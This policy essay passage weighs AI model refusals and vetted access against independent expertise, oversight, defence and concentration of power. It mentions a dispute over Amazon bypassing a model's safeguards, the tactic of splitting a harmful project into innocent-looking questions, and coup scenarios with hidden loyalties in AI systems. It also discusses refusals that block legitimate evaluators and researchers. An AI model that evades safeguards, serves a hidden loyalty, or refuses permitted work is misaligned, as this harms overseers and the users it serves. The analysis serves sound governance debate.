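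The faults that outsiders found in DES, Clipper and Dual_EC support the first two premises. AI companies now make many claims that call for similar checks. Google, for example, said that AI agents had built an operating system for $916, and *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses that claim to argue for independent evaluation.

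The June 2026 dispute over Amazon's method of bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards suggests that expertise is necessary but not sufficient for assessing such a bypass. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, concluded that Amazon's prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. To make these judgements, both also needed information that the public lacked. Moussouris had seen a copy of the findings, and Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

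Defenders of vetted access reply that approved evaluators can do this job better than outsiders. Even a skilled amateur cannot inspect a company's internal records, whereas METR used its access to show that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists pre-release evaluations as one of five current safeguards, and says they inform both the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. An evaluator inside the company can therefore influence how strict its filters are, which an outside critic rarely can.

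METR's access depends on the consent of Anthropic, the company it is checking. Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Evaluators who will need the same access next year have a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks them to. METR's published findings show no sign of this, but readers cannot see what an evaluator chose to leave out.

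An evaluator's independence therefore depends on what it can do after a dispute with the company. If it has other funding and can still test the public version of a model, it can reject bad terms. Refusals weaken that position. For example, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused their test prompts. A company that both blocks outside tests and chooses who may test inside has more control over its evaluators than if it did only one of these.

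Someone also has to be able to judge the evaluators' work. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which well-meant secrecy made this harder. In 2013 two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The discoverers got permission to withhold its genetic sequence because it might have helped an attacker. This severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterium that produced the toxin, they contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, and the threat turned out to be smaller than it had seemed.

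Companies can also use restricted access to discredit their critics. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned that if only licensed firms could build leading models, those firms could dismiss critics as "uninformed outsiders". They preferred that academics, companies and nonprofits all develop and evaluate such models. Under vetted access, a company can similarly tell a critic who tested last year's public model that the restricted one behaves differently, and the critic cannot check.

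Oversight does not require a large community of outsiders. Two people exposed the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC, and anyone who knew the relevant mathematics could check their reasoning. A field could lose many of its independent experts and still have enough for oversight, if those who remain are good and can see what they need to examine. Defence may need far more people than oversight does.

### Defence: many defenders or a few with better tools?

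Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching organisation fast.ai, responded to proposals to license advanced AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that most people would use powerful models "to create, and to protect". He thought broad access would let more people, with more kinds of expertise, defend against each threat, as open-source development had done in computer security.

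A simple formula shows the advantage of numbers. If each of *n* defenders has a chance *p* of finding a particular fault, and they search independently:

Chance that somebody finds the fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each defender has a 1 per cent chance of finding a fault, 100 defenders have a 63 per cent chance of finding it between them, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. But better tools can make up for smaller numbers. If they give each approved defender a 5 per cent chance, 50 approved defenders have a 92 per cent chance of finding the fault.

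Mozilla's experience suggests that the gain from tools can be large. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of the browser. An earlier, generally available model had helped the team find 22 security-sensitive bugs for a previous version. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the team may have searched harder the second time. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders could have looked for the same faults.

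The formula assumes that defenders do not all miss the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor listed "monoculture" among the dangers of licensing, since people who depend on the same few models may share those models' weaknesses. If the 50 approved defenders shared a blind spot that hid a fifth of all faults, they would find about 74 per cent of faults. Adding 100 approved defenders with the same blind spot would raise this only to 80 per cent, whereas adding 100 less well-equipped outsiders without that blind spot instead would raise it to 90 per cent.

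These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why outsiders matter most when they work differently from insiders. Refusals might even encourage such differences by pushing some outsiders to use other models or work by hand, though this benefit disappears if those outsiders give up instead.

Finding a fault protects people only if somebody can fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that this may not hold for other kinds of knowledge, because solutions can be hard to find and distribute.

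Software makers can often fix a security flaw quickly. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool used in a huge number of programs, and its maintainers released a first fix about two weeks later. Installing the fix everywhere was much slower, and in 2022 an American government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Many small organisations need somebody local who can find and update these copies, which is a strong reason to want computer security skills to be widespread.

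Medical countermeasures take longer, even when they are designed quickly. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise the first fully tested vaccines until December, and manufacturing enough doses for the world took even longer. An unrestricted assistant might help an independent virologist design a vaccine, but it could not provide a clinical trial or a factory. Meanwhile, a virus can spread from a single release, so one successful attacker could do more damage than thousands of amateur defenders could prevent.

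This does not justify equal secrecy about everything in biology. Lewis and colleagues thought that publishing the botulinum sequence could at worst give terrorists a new weapon, which would be hard to make and distribute, so the balance might favour at least limited disclosure. They were more cautious about a 2001 Australian experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, because doing the same to smallpox might cause a catastrophe for civilisation. Yet some experts thought that publishing the mousepox result had helped defenders, because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

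According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Their concern does not establish how likely such an attack is. The largest public laboratory trial with novices found at most a modest benefit from AI, though it used models from 2025.

Howard would rather control dangerous equipment than knowledge. If attackers could use a desktop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he argued, securing every such printer would be a large job, but much smaller than restricting the world's computers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes controls on DNA synthesis in a plan that also covers outbreak detection, tracing attacks to their source, and emergency response. Measures like these leave people free to learn, and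 some, such as outbreak detection, would also help against natural epidemics, which refusals cannot prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made resilience central to their position. Their longest statement of it is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects depend on how people adopt it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026): "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central." They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on keeping these models from attackers.

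If Kapoor and colleagues are right, skilled people outside the leading companies become more valuable, because every hospital and water company needs someone who can respond when prevention fails. But they also argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits what AI can achieve. Removing refusals would not by itself give these organisations the staff or procedures to use the extra help.

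Critics of the June withdrawal also argued that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Moussouris said that any fix for the problem Amazon had found would make the model less useful for defence. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American that attackers could enter American networks through a weaker partner abroad, so restrictions on foreign defenders also endanger Americans. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity in England, said "people will find other ways around" outright bans. These critics were objecting to the loss of a whole model, so their warnings apply less strongly to a filter that sends some requests to a weaker model.

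### Power: who decides who may learn?

The argument about power is that a few companies decide who can get advanced help and on what terms, which gives them leverage over the people who depend on it. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls the result a "permissioned frontier". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He objected to Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research because the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He allows that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

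An analyst who relies on a hosted model might avoid criticising the company behind it for fear of losing access, although there is no known case of Anthropic or OpenAI threatening a critic in this way. The company has less leverage while open-weight models are only a few months behind, because the analyst can switch to one. The argument therefore depends on step 3, which concerns substitutes.

Howard feared a more extreme outcome. He argued that people with full access to powerful models would use them to build better ones and could become more powerful than any state. Anyone who wanted power would then try to steal the models or take over the organisations that controlled them. When he wrote this in 2023, the best open models were well behind GPT-4. The gap is narrower today, which makes a permanent divide look less likely, but open-weight developers might not have narrowed it under the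 licensing rules he opposed.

Opponents of open access reply that it could also give power to people who want to coerce others. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that Claude Mythos reduces the number of people a group needs to cause targeted disruption. That could make a small criminal group more dangerous if everyone had such a model, and a small group of officials or executives more dangerous if only they had it.

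In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar focus on the danger from officials and executives. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and state officials, and enough refusals could stop them. AI systems that do this work could remove that check. The report describes several ways this might happen. Leaders could deploy systems that obey only them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Davidson discusses coups by companies as well as by heads of state.

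Vetted access can resemble the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about, but their remedy is to share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, so that no small group has them alone, rather than to release everything. By that standard, Project Glasswing reduced one danger by giving about 200 organisations the use of Mythos, but it left Anthropic in charge of the model. *The coup that arrived early* overstates the danger when it says that Mythos and Glasswing made the scenarios in Davidson's report look like "a description of the present". Glasswing's members received help with securing software, on Anthropic's terms, which falls far short of the means to seize a state.

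People also keep their skills when they change jobs or fall out with their employer, whereas a company or government can withdraw access to a model at any time. But skill gives little protection against somebody who controls enough capable AI systems. A ruler whose AI systems obeyed orders would not need to know how to write an exploit, and even if many citizens were capable hackers, they would have no say in what those systems did.

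In a coup, the skills of people inside institutions may matter more than those of independent experts. Soldiers, officials and engineers can obstruct an illegitimate order only while their leaders still need them. If they have come to rely on AI so much that they can no longer do their work without it, they cannot easily take that work back when someone turns the system against them. The experiments on learning with AI suggest that this loss of skill is more likely when AI does the work than when it refuses.

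OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. A model that followed this instruction would help keep power dispersed by refusing. But Anthropic can change the constitution. The document also covers Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Those specialised models would be the most useful to someone trying to seize power.

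### Remedies by the step they address

A remedy for one step may do nothing for the others. For example, admitting more people to vetted access would not bring newcomers back to an empty forum.

| Remedy | Steps | What it could change | Who might still lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower filters | 1 | Fewer blocked explanations and routine requests | Experts whose own subject stays blocked |
| Individual credentials | 1 and 5 | Admission by skill or record instead of employer | Newcomers with no record |
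| Appeals | 1 and 5 | Correction of mistaken blocks and rejections | People whom the rules exclude on purpose |
| Public-interest access | 5 and 6 | Advanced access that does not depend on one company's goodwill | Anyone outside the chosen projects |
| Training outside firms | 2 to 4 | More newcomers and more practice | People who need the newest models |

Narrower filters help most where an assistant can explain a subject without completing a dangerous task. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give the most useful answer that stays within safety limits, for instance by explaining a principle and leaving out the operational details. This should help learners more than a bare refusal. However, Wybitul points out that an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, so a filter that passes every harmless question may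 let the whole project through. He suggests keeping a model's virology knowledge in a separate module that only authorised users can access, though nobody has yet shown that this would work.

Wybitul mainly proposes replacing blanket refusals with access based on credentials. Users who pass an identity check, which costs the provider less than $2 per user, could ask about moderately risky topics. The riskiest topics would require a professional qualification, such as a certificate in handling dangerous pathogens. He calls this "a strict improvement over the status quo" for people whom models already refuse, because they gain a way to get access and lose nothing.

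That holds only if developers don't respond by refusing more. Once a developer has a vetted route, each additional refusal looks less harmful, since legitimate users can apply. Under Wybitul's own framework, assistants would refuse borderline requests by default, including some that they currently answer. He estimates that even a very crude version, with verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. But those queries would come largely from the people who study pathogens.

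Credentials could give independent experts access to the higher tiers, which the present rules open only to organisations. A developer could accept someone with no employer who has a record of responsibly reporting flaws or has passed a practical examination. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real names to sensitive questions risks surveillance and leaks, and that some countries lack the necessary certificates. He proposes temporary manual approval for people in those countries. Beginners would need another route, such as supervised access with an experienced person vouching for them.

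Appeals would correct individual mistakes in vetting. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a possible model. It lets users take disputes over a platform's moderation decisions to certified outside bodies, whose rulings are not binding. A similar body for vetted access would need developers to give reasons for each rejection, but OpenAI's support staff currently cannot explain the checks behind a failed verification. An appeal would not help a lone researcher who wants assistance with exploits, because the rules exclude that person deliberately.

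Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, in which scientists from different institutions would share computing power and advanced models paid for with public and philanthropic money. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but thinks scarcity might lead to methods that those companies overlook. The commons would help oversight most if its members could test models without the developer's consent. It would also have to choose its members, and if it chose only professors, more people would have permission to use advanced models but self-taught experts would still be excluded.

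Funding training outside firms addresses the middle of the chain most directly. Grants could support security contests, community laboratories and the time of experienced mentors, who pass on what documents leave out. The American government's CyberCorps programme, by contrast, pays for students' cybersecurity degrees but requires them to work in government afterwards, so the expertise it adds goes straight into institutions. A scholarship without that condition would do more for independent expertise, though its holders would still face the same filters as everyone else.
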